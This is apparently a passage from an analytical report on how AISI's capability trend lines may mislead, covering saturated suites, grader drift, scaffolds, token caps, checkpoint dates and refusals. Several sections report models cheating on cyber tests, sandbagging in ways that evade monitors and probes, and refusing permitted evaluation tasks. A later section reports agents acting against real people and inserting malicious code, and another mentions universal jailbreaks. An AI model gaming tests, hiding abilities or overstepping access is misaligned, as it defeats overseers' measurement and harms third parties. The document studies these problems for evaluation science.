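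METR's revision gives a rough idea of how much AISI's undisclosed changes could matter. If AISI's cyber suite changed as much as METR's did, a doubling time of eight months could have been about six to ten months on a different version. Even ten months is fast, so the finding that cyber ability grew quickly would still hold. But readers can't tell eight months from six without knowing how the tasks changed.

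### When models run out of hard tasks

Testers sometimes have to change a suite because it has saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tasks no longer separate them. AISI's narrow cyber suite saturated in spring 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the token budget, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the budget.

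Testers can measure a model's time horizon only if it fails some tasks. If it never fails the longest ones, its horizon could be 15 hours or 150, and the data would fit either. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upwards. Some of the failures the method needs come from the 2.5-million-token cap, without which success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

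METR had the same problem. Its new suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, still described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks take more work to add because someone has to spend days doing them to provide a human time. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a suite with tasks twice as long would postpone saturation by less than five months.

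Saturation can also make progress look slower. Once a success rate reaches 95%, it can rise only five more percentage points, however much better the next model is. At the other extreme, models that fail every expert-level task all score zero, even if some came close to succeeding.

Since the Trends Report, AISI has relied more on cyber ranges for the strongest models. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. The ranges may therefore saturate soon as well. AISI says it is building new ranges, extending existing ones and adding active defences.

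AISI does not use the ranges to estimate time horizons because it had only two of them in May 2026, so they don't extend the published trend line. It has since run seven models on both an existing range and a new one, 122 runs in all. This is the method of shared test-takers and could link the two ranges, but the same number left Costa's estimate so uncertain. A range with active defenders would be harder to link because models would need to avoid detection as well as break in, and more overlap can't put tests of two different skills on one scale.

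### Many benchmarks on one scale

Another way to deal with saturation is to combine several tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on who answered which questions correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's running score of AI ability.

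They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, both with α equal to 1. A model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A newer model that took only the hard benchmark and scored 50% must have a capability of 3, and the formula implies that it would have scored 95% on the easy one.

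Ho and colleagues estimated each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, which let them compare one benchmark with another. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The equation fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, so they had to set one benchmark's difficulty to zero. The unit is also arbitrary, so a capability of 2 does not mean a model is twice as able as one with a capability of 1.

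On this scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues found that their scale correlates strongly with METR's time horizons, and by their conversions this pace equals a doubling of the horizon every four to five months. This result draws on a much wider set of tests and supports the faster estimates of progress, although most of those tests have little to do with hacking.

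Ho and colleagues admit that the single number is a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and some Gemini models did the reverse. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Some of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so the index has the same problems as the tests it combines. Several benchmarks on the same subject can also outweigh the rest. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions overlap.

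Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object to item response theory itself because it treats a test-taker's mistakes as random once ability and difficulty are accounted for. That may be roughly true of people, but AI models make systematic mistakes, for example when someone rewords a question or adds an irrelevant detail. Two models with the same number of correct answers can also get different ability scores, depending on which questions they missed. Jo and Wilson argue that testers should say what they mean by capability before they choose a method, but they do not argue against using this one.

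The choice of scale can also change the answer. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the scale that the Epoch formula uses, the slope between the two tests was 0.976, which is close to an even shift in scores. On a logarithmic scale it was 1.984, which would mean that the new test stretched differences to about twice their size. Costa doesn't treat either scale as the only correct one, and the two exams test somewhat different skills.

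Andrew Ho's NAEP paper offers a partial defence of combined scores. Economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that changes over time, and people accept that mobile phones have replaced rotary phones in it. A capability index could work the same way, with new benchmarks replacing saturated ones, but a given score would no longer stand for a fixed set of things a model can do. AISI could accept that for a trend line meant only to show the pace of progress. An index would not work for a milestone such as 50% on apprentice-level tasks, which needs a test whose meaning doesn't change.

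### Graders and cheating

The tasks can stay the same while the scoring changes. Other language models grade most of AISI's biology and chemistry answers, and companies update those models too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that moving to a newer version of the same grader shifted automated essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Two graders that agreed equally well with human markers' rankings differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

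If the grader of AISI's laboratory protocols drifted by 13% of its range, a protocol could move from 4.5 to 5.7 and cross the feasibility mark of 5. This only illustrates the scale, because essays are not laboratory protocols. AISI checked some protocols in the laboratory and describes validating its automated graders as a significant focus, but it doesn't say whether the same version of the grader marked every model on the chart. Giving each model ten attempts doesn't correct for drift, because averaging reduces random variation but not bias.

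Testers can repair this kind of drift more easily than a change of tasks, because they can save a model's answers and have the new grader mark them again. *LLM Judges as Raters* also suggests re-marking a small fixed sample on a schedule. In its tests, re-marking 20 essays caught four of the five shifts.

Most cyber tasks avoid the grader problem because the model has to find a hidden string of characters, which a computer can check exactly. But the model may get the string by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking any shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the scope of the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos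 Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These rates include only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher.

AISI says that staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated the results. Manual reading is a stronger safeguard than an automated monitor alone, but AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve, and a rushed evaluation leaves less time for reading. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

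For a trend line, the number of successful cheats that testers miss matters more than the number of attempts. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat. But even if the rate of attempts stays constant, more capable models may succeed more often and leave fewer traces, which would inflate later scores and steepen the line. The effect would be small on an average over many tasks but larger on the longest tasks, where cheating through one task of six would raise a score from zero to 17%. Catching a cheat can bias a score downward if testers mark the run as a failure, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

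Fixing a task that models can exploit also changes the test. METR's January revision removed or rewrote tasks partly because models could exploit them, and a model that had scored well by exploiting one would score lower on the repaired version. To separate the effect of the repair from a real change in ability, testers need to run some of the older models on the repaired tasks.

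## Whether models got the same tools, budget and effort

Testers who kept the tasks, the grader and the human times the same for two years could still draw a misleading trend line, because a model's score also depends on its scaffold, its token budget and how hard staff work to get a good performance out of it. Testers can hold these fixed, so that a difference between two scores comes from the models, or improve them for each model, so that each score is as close as possible to the best that model can do.

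A single trend line can't both measure the rate of progress and support a safety judgement. Measuring the rate requires test conditions that hold back early and late models in the same proportion, and the obvious way to get them is to keep the tools, budget and effort fixed. A safety judgement requires the testers' best effort, because someone who wants to misuse a model can write a better scaffold and pay for more tokens. A fixed, simple set-up will understate the danger, but if testers improve the set-up every year, the trend will mix progress in the models with progress in the testers' tools.

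AISI settled on a common method for best-effort testing quite late. Its *Science of Evaluations* page dates its elicitation protocol to 16 July 2025, when the institute had been testing models for about 20 months. Under this checklist, staff should set a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and write up both failed and successful experiments. AISI described existing methods as often inconsistent and hard to carry over from one model or task to another. It also cited research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Differences in effort on that scale could be mistaken for a new generation of models.

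AISI called for shared practices across the field, and a year later a network of institutes published NAAIMES (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that covers elicitation experiments. These documents don't change how AISI tested the models of 2023 and 2024.

### What better scaffolds added

A chart in the Trends Report shows how much a scaffold can matter on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. One line follows the strongest model at each date in a simple loop, and the other follows the strongest agent, meaning the best model in the best scaffold that anyone outside AISI had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI doesn't say whether that is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the model in the simple loop solved half the tasks, the best agent would have solved about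 70% on the first reading and 90% on the second. Either way, the newest model in a simple loop did not match the best agent from the previous generation.

The two lines have since moved closer together. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less, whether the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or whether scaffold builders had not caught up with the newest models.

If the gap between the model in the simple loop and the best agent shrinks, their trend lines have different slopes. Suppose that over a year, on the same tests, the model in the simple loop goes from 50% to 75% while the best agent goes from 70% to 80%. The first line rises by 25 points and the second by 10. Someone interested in the models themselves would look at the steeper line, and someone interested in what people could do with AI that year would look at the flatter one.

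AISI ran the other scaffold experiment itself, on cyber tasks. Staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold. They changed its command-line tool, added material on known attack patterns to its instructions, and restructured the agent to handle long tasks better. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points at the same 2.5-million-token budget. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, equivalent at that success rate to a nearly eightfold increase in the token budget.

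AISI gives two different accounts of where it measured the 10-point gain. In the main text, it reports the gain on the "development set", the tasks that staff use for trying things out. In the chart's caption, it reports the gain on its cyber task set and says that staff tuned on a separate development set. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had tuned for, some of it would probably not carry over to other tasks.

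The larger gap is that AISI did not build a special scaffold for every model and doesn't mark which points on the trend charts had one. It compared the new scaffold with its "previous-best" one, so it had more than one version over the two years. If only the last few models had the improved scaffold, and it added 10 points on apprentice-level cyber tasks too, a quarter of the 40-point rise there would come from the scaffold rather than the models. AISI could rule this out by stating which scaffold each chart used.

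In May 2026 AISI wrote that it uses a simple agent scaffold for its cyber time horizons, partly so that it can compare models. This applies to the trend line with a 4.7-month doubling time. It's less clear whether AISI used the same scaffold for every point on the earlier line, which has an eight-month doubling time.

Testers can also take tools away. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It had given the agents this access to match what an attacker would have. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened the controls and could resume most of its testing. A model tested under the new controls could score lower than an equally able model tested before them. Rerunning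 a few earlier models under the new controls would measure the difference.

### The cap of 2.5 million tokens

The token budget is better documented than the scaffold. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, has a chart of results on the two easier levels of cyber task, running from GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2022 to Mythos Preview. Every model had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Models up to Claude 4 Opus had ten attempts per task and models from GPT-5 onwards had five, which makes the later averages noisier but doesn't push them up or down.

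AISI used a cap of 50 million tokens for practitioner and expert tasks and charted only models released since August 2025. Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks comes from that chart. It should be added to an older trend line only if the older models are known to have had the same budget.

The lower cap leaves enough failures to calculate a time horizon and makes AISI's results comparable over time. AISI said in May 2026 that the cap understates what models can do. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that fixed spending can keep scores apart when a larger budget would let every model solve nearly everything. But METR adds that a score at fixed spending gives you most of the information you need only if the score levels off at fairly low spending.

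For a long time, cyber scores levelled off as token budgets grew. Older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. That changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI ran part of its private cyber suite at up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran part of its own at up to 1,000 turns. Both found that the newer models kept improving with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

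The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI's example is a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over five points. At that rate, a limit of either 2.5 million or 50 million tokens is arbitrary.

### What AISI found when it raised the budget

The cyber results did not show whether larger budgets help in other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from AISI, tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the power used to train it. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released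 between May 2025 and March 2026.

All six models worked in the same simple scaffold and had ten attempts at each task. When an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model, so that the model could continue beyond its normal memory. A model could submit an answer, then revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half the attempts the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the tokens ran out, when the model kept repeating itself or, in the half with feedback, when it got the answer fully right.

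The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual range of published budgets to the cap in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, up to | Cap in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
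| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of error for each that is nearly as large as the gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

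The table shows only small gains in software engineering because it starts at the several million tokens that published software tests already allow, and most of the gain comes before that point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same work, reports a larger gain on those benchmarks, about 25%, because it measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's cyber results, which covered ten models on 71 narrow tasks at up to 50 million tokens and five models on the cyber range The Last Ones at up to 100 million. At the cap, all ten models were still improving on the narrow tasks, as were three of the five on the range. The threshold for "still improving" is low, at one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. The size of the gains on the range is better evidence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step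 Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance there by up to 59%, without requiring special skill from the person running the model.

AISI thinks that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. This would explain why the medical scores hardly moved. It also suggests that the budget matters less for the biology and chemistry trend lines in the Trends Report, which rest largely on written answers. Humanity's Last Exam also consists of written answers and gained nearly 12 points, but much of that came from models that were told whether each answer was right and tried again, feedback that someone asking a model for help with an experiment can't readily give. Those models gained 15.5 points with the feedback and 8.3 without it.

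Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but the reductions were uneven. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

How testers divide the same total budget can change the slope of the trend line. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On all five benchmarks, older models tended to gain more from the short attempts than newer ones, and a few of the newest did worse with them on FrontierMath. A tester who switched from averaging attempts to counting the best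 of ten would therefore tend to flatten the line.

### From two hours to 14

AISI applied the same approach to its cyber time horizons, using the 80% reliability threshold. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

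The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite took 12 hours in May, so unless AISI had since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI also used a penalised fit, which keeps an estimate from becoming infinite when a model fails almost no tasks. When failures are that rare, the result depends partly on how strong the tester makes the penalty. The finding that the horizon is several times longer with more tokens is much more reliable than the 14-hour figure.

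METR's review raises another caveat. Testers can get a score at a small budget by running a model with a large one and counting only what it had solved by the time it reached the smaller limit. AISI's description of its fit suggests it did something like this. But a model that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might work differently from one that expects 50 million, just as a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. If so, this method could understate the low-budget horizon and overstate the gain from extra tokens.

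Other researchers have found a similar effect on different tasks. Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. This minimum rose with the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

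The data scatter widely around this pattern, and better models can depart from it. Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for any of the longest narrow tasks. AISI accepts that the minimum token count may fall as models improve.

### Why nobody should divide 4.7 months by 1.6

For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A reader might divide AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months by 1.6 and conclude that cyber capability really doubles every 2.9 months, or about 89 days.

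That division mixes two different fits. The 4.7-month figure comes from models released between late 2024 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The July comparison covers only the past year and includes GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts that year's doubling times at 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. So the division's result of 89 days would be at the slow end of the range for the small budget and about twice as long as AISI's estimate for the large one.

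Neither range is a safe basis for a forecast, because a short stretch of recent models is too little evidence to choose between growth rates so far apart. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 275-fold if it doubled every 45 days, and about 25-fold if it doubled every 79 days.

### Does a fixed set-up solve the problem?

Keeping tools and budgets fixed across models removes one source of a false rise in the trend line, but the slope can still be wrong because the same limits can hold back some models more than others.

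AISI's figures allow a rough check. A doubling time of 79 days, the middle of the range at 2.5 million tokens, gives about 4.6 doublings in a year. A line 60% steeper would give about 7.4, or 2.8 more. At the current frontier, the larger budget raises the horizon from 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven, which is also 2.8 doublings. These figures are consistent if the leading model of a year earlier gained almost nothing from 20 times as many tokens. In that case, the cap would have hidden almost none of that model's horizon and about six-sevenths of the newest model's.

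A fixed scaffold may make progress look faster. On SWE-bench, the simple loop trailed the best agents by less in 2025 than in late 2024, so a trend line based on the simple loop throughout would rise faster than one based on the best agents. AISI's cyber horizons use both a simple scaffold and a fixed cap, which makes progress look slower. AISI has measured how the cap affects the slope but has published no similar test for the scaffold, and results on software tasks can't replace a test on cyber tasks.

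Models given the same number of tokens can still differ widely in cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 an attempt at a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could give DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times as many tokens. A trend line drawn at equal cost would therefore look different from AISI's and might rank some models differently.

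The token budget also makes the match between AISI's cyber trend and the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated from METR's software results less convincing. According to METR's 2025 paper, which AISI's review quotes, METR gave models enough tokens for their performance to level off. AISI cut models off while the newer ones were still improving. With a larger budget, AISI's doubling time would probably have been shorter and the match less close.

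### The case for keeping the cap

A trend line measured under a token cap is still useful because it shows how fast models are getting better at what they can do with 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets show what people with few resources could do. On AISI's cyber ranges, each generation of models still beat the one before it at the same budget.

The token cap may affect rankings less than it affects horizons. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow cyber tasks and the 2.5-million-token cap to allow comparison with older results. It matched each open model to a closed model of similar ability, and the matches stayed the same when it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. So the larger budget did not change AISI's estimate of how many months the open models were behind on these tasks.

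Cost is a fairly weak reason for keeping the cap at 2.5 million tokens. In the March study, an attempt at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which a government institute can afford. But the scores keep rising. Another twentyfold increase would take the budget to a billion tokens, which is what a recent model used to make progress on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch. If cost rose in line with tokens, each attempt would cost about $200 and each model about $70,000. Testers have to set a limit somewhere, and raising it whenever models improve would bring back the changing budgets that the cap was meant to prevent.

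But AISI shouldn't use the capped score to judge safety, because at $10 an attempt, most attackers could afford far more than 2.5 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking trends by comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. A chart would have one line for 2.5 million tokens, another for 50 million and so on. The line for the largest budget would come closest to best effort, and the gaps between lines would show how much a lower cap hides. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Matching budgets is harder for older models. For its April chart of The Last Ones, AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million tokens, while the newer models got 100 million. Because the chart plots progress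 against tokens used, readers can still compare all the models at 10 million.

### Models that hold back

If a model deliberately conceals an ability, which AISI calls sandbagging, a better scaffold or a larger budget may not reveal it. If newer models sandbagged more than older ones, the trend line would flatten even as capability rose.

AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests with an automated monitor. It found no case where a model's written reasoning showed an intention to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. AISI concluded that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had probably not affected its recent results, but acknowledged that the monitor could have missed some cases.

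The monitor can judge only what a model writes down, and AISI's own experiments show how it could fail. Models can underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, including open models several generations behind the frontier. Other research has found that models can underperform subtly enough to fool automated monitors, and more easily on complex tasks. AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a complex task, possibly because hard tasks produce many honest mistakes that look deliberate. AISI's probes, which look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but also lost accuracy on the larger one.

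Fine-tuning might be a stronger check. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) built models with hidden abilities and then tried to recover those abilities. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, so it has had to do without the method that worked best on the task most like its own agent tests.

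## Which version of each model was tested, and under what access

When a company lets AISI test a closed model, it decides whether to supply the public version or a checkpoint from before release, whether to switch off any safeguards, and whether to allow fine-tuning. Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are part of the model, such as training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Others are separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges.

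The charts in the Trends Report mix results from different kinds of access. AISI says it tested some checkpoints before public release or with different safeguards from the public version, and that it often could not fine-tune the models. AISI doesn't mark which conditions applied to which points.

### The access AISI asked for

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, lists what outside testers need. Companies should supply both the version of a model they plan to release and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers should be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. They also need enough time before release and regular talks with the company's own testers. Fourteen months later, AISI still often lacked fine-tuning access.

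AISI's access must have changed over the period the charts cover, since it can't have had pre-release access to any model from 2022 or most of 2023. It reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, so any pre-release checkpoints must be among the later points.

These checkpoints could make the later scores too low. A company may keep improving a model until its release, but AISI plots the checkpoint's score at the release date. In 2024 AISI was considering testing mostly on "proxy" models, which companies could supply earlier than the final version. It said defining how similar a proxy must be was an open scientific question. If the proxies were weaker than the final models, the line would be slightly too flat.

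### First release dates and later checkpoints

The dating rule causes a larger error at the other end of the charts, where AISI tested later checkpoints of some models but plotted the results at the models' first release dates.

Suppose a company releases a model in January 2023 that can handle 10-minute tasks, and by September has updated it to handle 20-minute tasks. The best model of January 2025 handles 80-minute tasks, so task length has doubled three times in 24 months, or once every eight months. A tester who runs only the September version but plots it at January 2023 would find two doublings in 24 months, or one every 12. Plotting that version at September 2023 would give two doublings in 16 months, which is the correct rate of one every eight.

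The misplaced point can also keep other models off the best-so-far line. A rival released in May 2023 that could handle 15-minute tasks would have been the best model at the time, but it would not raise the line, which would already be at 20 minutes.

METR's results for two versions of GPT-4 give an idea of how much the dating rule might matter. On METR's old task suite, the November 2023 version's horizon was about two-thirds of a doubling longer than the March 2023 version's. On the new suite, the two were nearly equal. If the first point on AISI's cyber line was too high by two-thirds of a doubling, the true increase over 30 months was about 4.4 doublings instead of 3.75, and the doubling time was about 6.8 months instead of eight. This calculation uses only the two ends of the line, and a fit through all the points would probably move less. The dating rule may therefore have added about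 a month to AISI's estimate, based on the old suite, or almost nothing, based on the new one.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's note about later checkpoints covers only models released before 2025, but the problem can affect newer models too. In May 2026, AISI reported that it had received a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview since its first evaluation of the model, published in April. The newer checkpoint did better on cyber tests than the first and completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI said that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

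Under the Trends Report's dating rule, the newer checkpoint's score would be plotted at the date when Anthropic first released Mythos Preview. AISI published its two sets of results less than two months apart, so the error would be small, but it would be larger for a model that a company kept updating for a year. Suppose a company improved a product from 20-minute tasks to 80-minute tasks over 12 months under the same name. A tester who ran only the last checkpoint and plotted it at the first release would show a jump to 80 minutes followed by a flat year.

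Testers can avoid this by treating each checkpoint as a separate model with its own date, as METR did with the two versions of GPT-4. The approach works only if the company tells testers which checkpoint they have and when it was finished.

### Refusals and tool faults in 6,390 transcripts

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. The best public evidence of how often models refuse in AISI's tests comes from its transcripts, the logs of everything an agent wrote and did. In October 2025, AISI published a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted every one of 71 cyber tasks ten times. It labelled the models by developer, A or B, and numbered them from oldest to newest. The developers released these checkpoints between February 2024 and May 2025.

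Model B4 refused outright in about 30% of its attempts, mostly by entering an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI called this a serious fault because AISI could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it never tried. The next model, B5, gave a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

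Other models started a task and then gave up. A1, B2 and B3 told the user the task was impossible, asked for help or wrote long summaries of their progress, and used their tools less as they did so. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, while an agent that follows the scaffold's instructions calls one in almost every message. Whenever a message had no tool call, the software added a prompt to continue, which used part of the token budget. AISI thought better prompts might have raised the rate of tool use.

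The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. Some of that gap may exist because the older models gave up, which the newest models almost never did in the 20 tasks AISI checked for it. Among the newest models, A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high", so their scores may be too low as well.

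AISI could not tell from the data whether the models would have solved more tasks without these faults, although it thought B4 might have done much better. The scores may understate the safety risk, since an attacker could rewrite the prompt.

The scoring method also affects how much refusals matter. In its review, AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so an occasional refusal made little difference. The Trends Report uses the average over all attempts, so each refusal lowers the score.

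### How reduced safeguards could steepen the line

If AISI tested early models with refusals and later ones without, some of the rise on its charts would come from the change in access. Suppose an early model can solve 20% of the tasks but refuses at random on 30% of attempts, so it scores 14%. A later model can solve 50%, and the company has switched off its safeguards, so it scores 50%. The chart shows a gain of 36 points when the true gain is 30. If both models had refused 30% of the time, they would have scored 14% and 35%, a gain of 21 points, though the ratio between the scores would have been correct.

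Refusals have a larger effect on time horizons. If a model refuses 30% of attempts at tasks of any length, the horizon formula, with β equal to 1, becomes

p = 0.7 / (1 + t/h)

This equals 50% when t is 0.4h, so a model with a true horizon of 60 minutes would appear to have a horizon of 24 minutes. That understates the horizon by about 1.3 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at AISI's eight-month doubling time. The model would have no 80% horizon, because it could never succeed more than 70% of the time, even on the shortest task.

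If the first model on AISI's cyber line had lost 1.3 doublings in this way and the last had lost none, about 2.4 of the 3.75 doublings would be real, and the true doubling time would be about 12 months. This is an extreme case. B4, which had the worst refusals of the nine models in AISI's review, was one of the later ones. But the review includes no models from 2023, and the cyber line starts early that year.

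Some evidence suggests that AISI's access to models without safeguards grew. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from August, switching off the developers' cyber classifiers was standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic also describes running models without their public cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. But the usage-policy warnings in B5's transcripts show that at least one developer's safeguards were active in some of AISI's earlier cyber runs. AISI may have changed its practice after those runs, or its access may have differed between developers.

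A reader can't tell from the Trends Report how far this affected the charts. AISI says some models had "different safeguards", but not whether these were weaker, how many models had them or when it tested those models. It also gives no refusal rates, although its own review of transcripts had recommended two months earlier that testers publish such checks with their results. AISI could mark each point as "public version" or "safeguards reduced" without naming the model.

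Differences in access probably affect the biology trend line most, because companies defend most heavily against biological misuse. The Trends Report says an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological requests and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. If AISI had tested only public versions, refusals might have become more common over time and flattened the line. If it had tested earlier models with safeguards and later ones without them, the line would be too steep.

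AISI could also get around refusals with universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. It found one for every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI doesn't say whether it used jailbreaks in the tests behind its capability charts.

### What changed after July 2026

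AISI changed its cyber tests again after the July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them.

These changes could raise or lower scores. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and an agent that can't reach a tool may fail a task it would otherwise have solved. The new monitoring can block actions outside the rules, which would prevent some of the successes that earlier models got by breaking them. But AISI also found that errors in the task prompt had sometimes misled agents into thinking they had to break the rules to finish. It is adding checks that the intended route works, which could raise scores.

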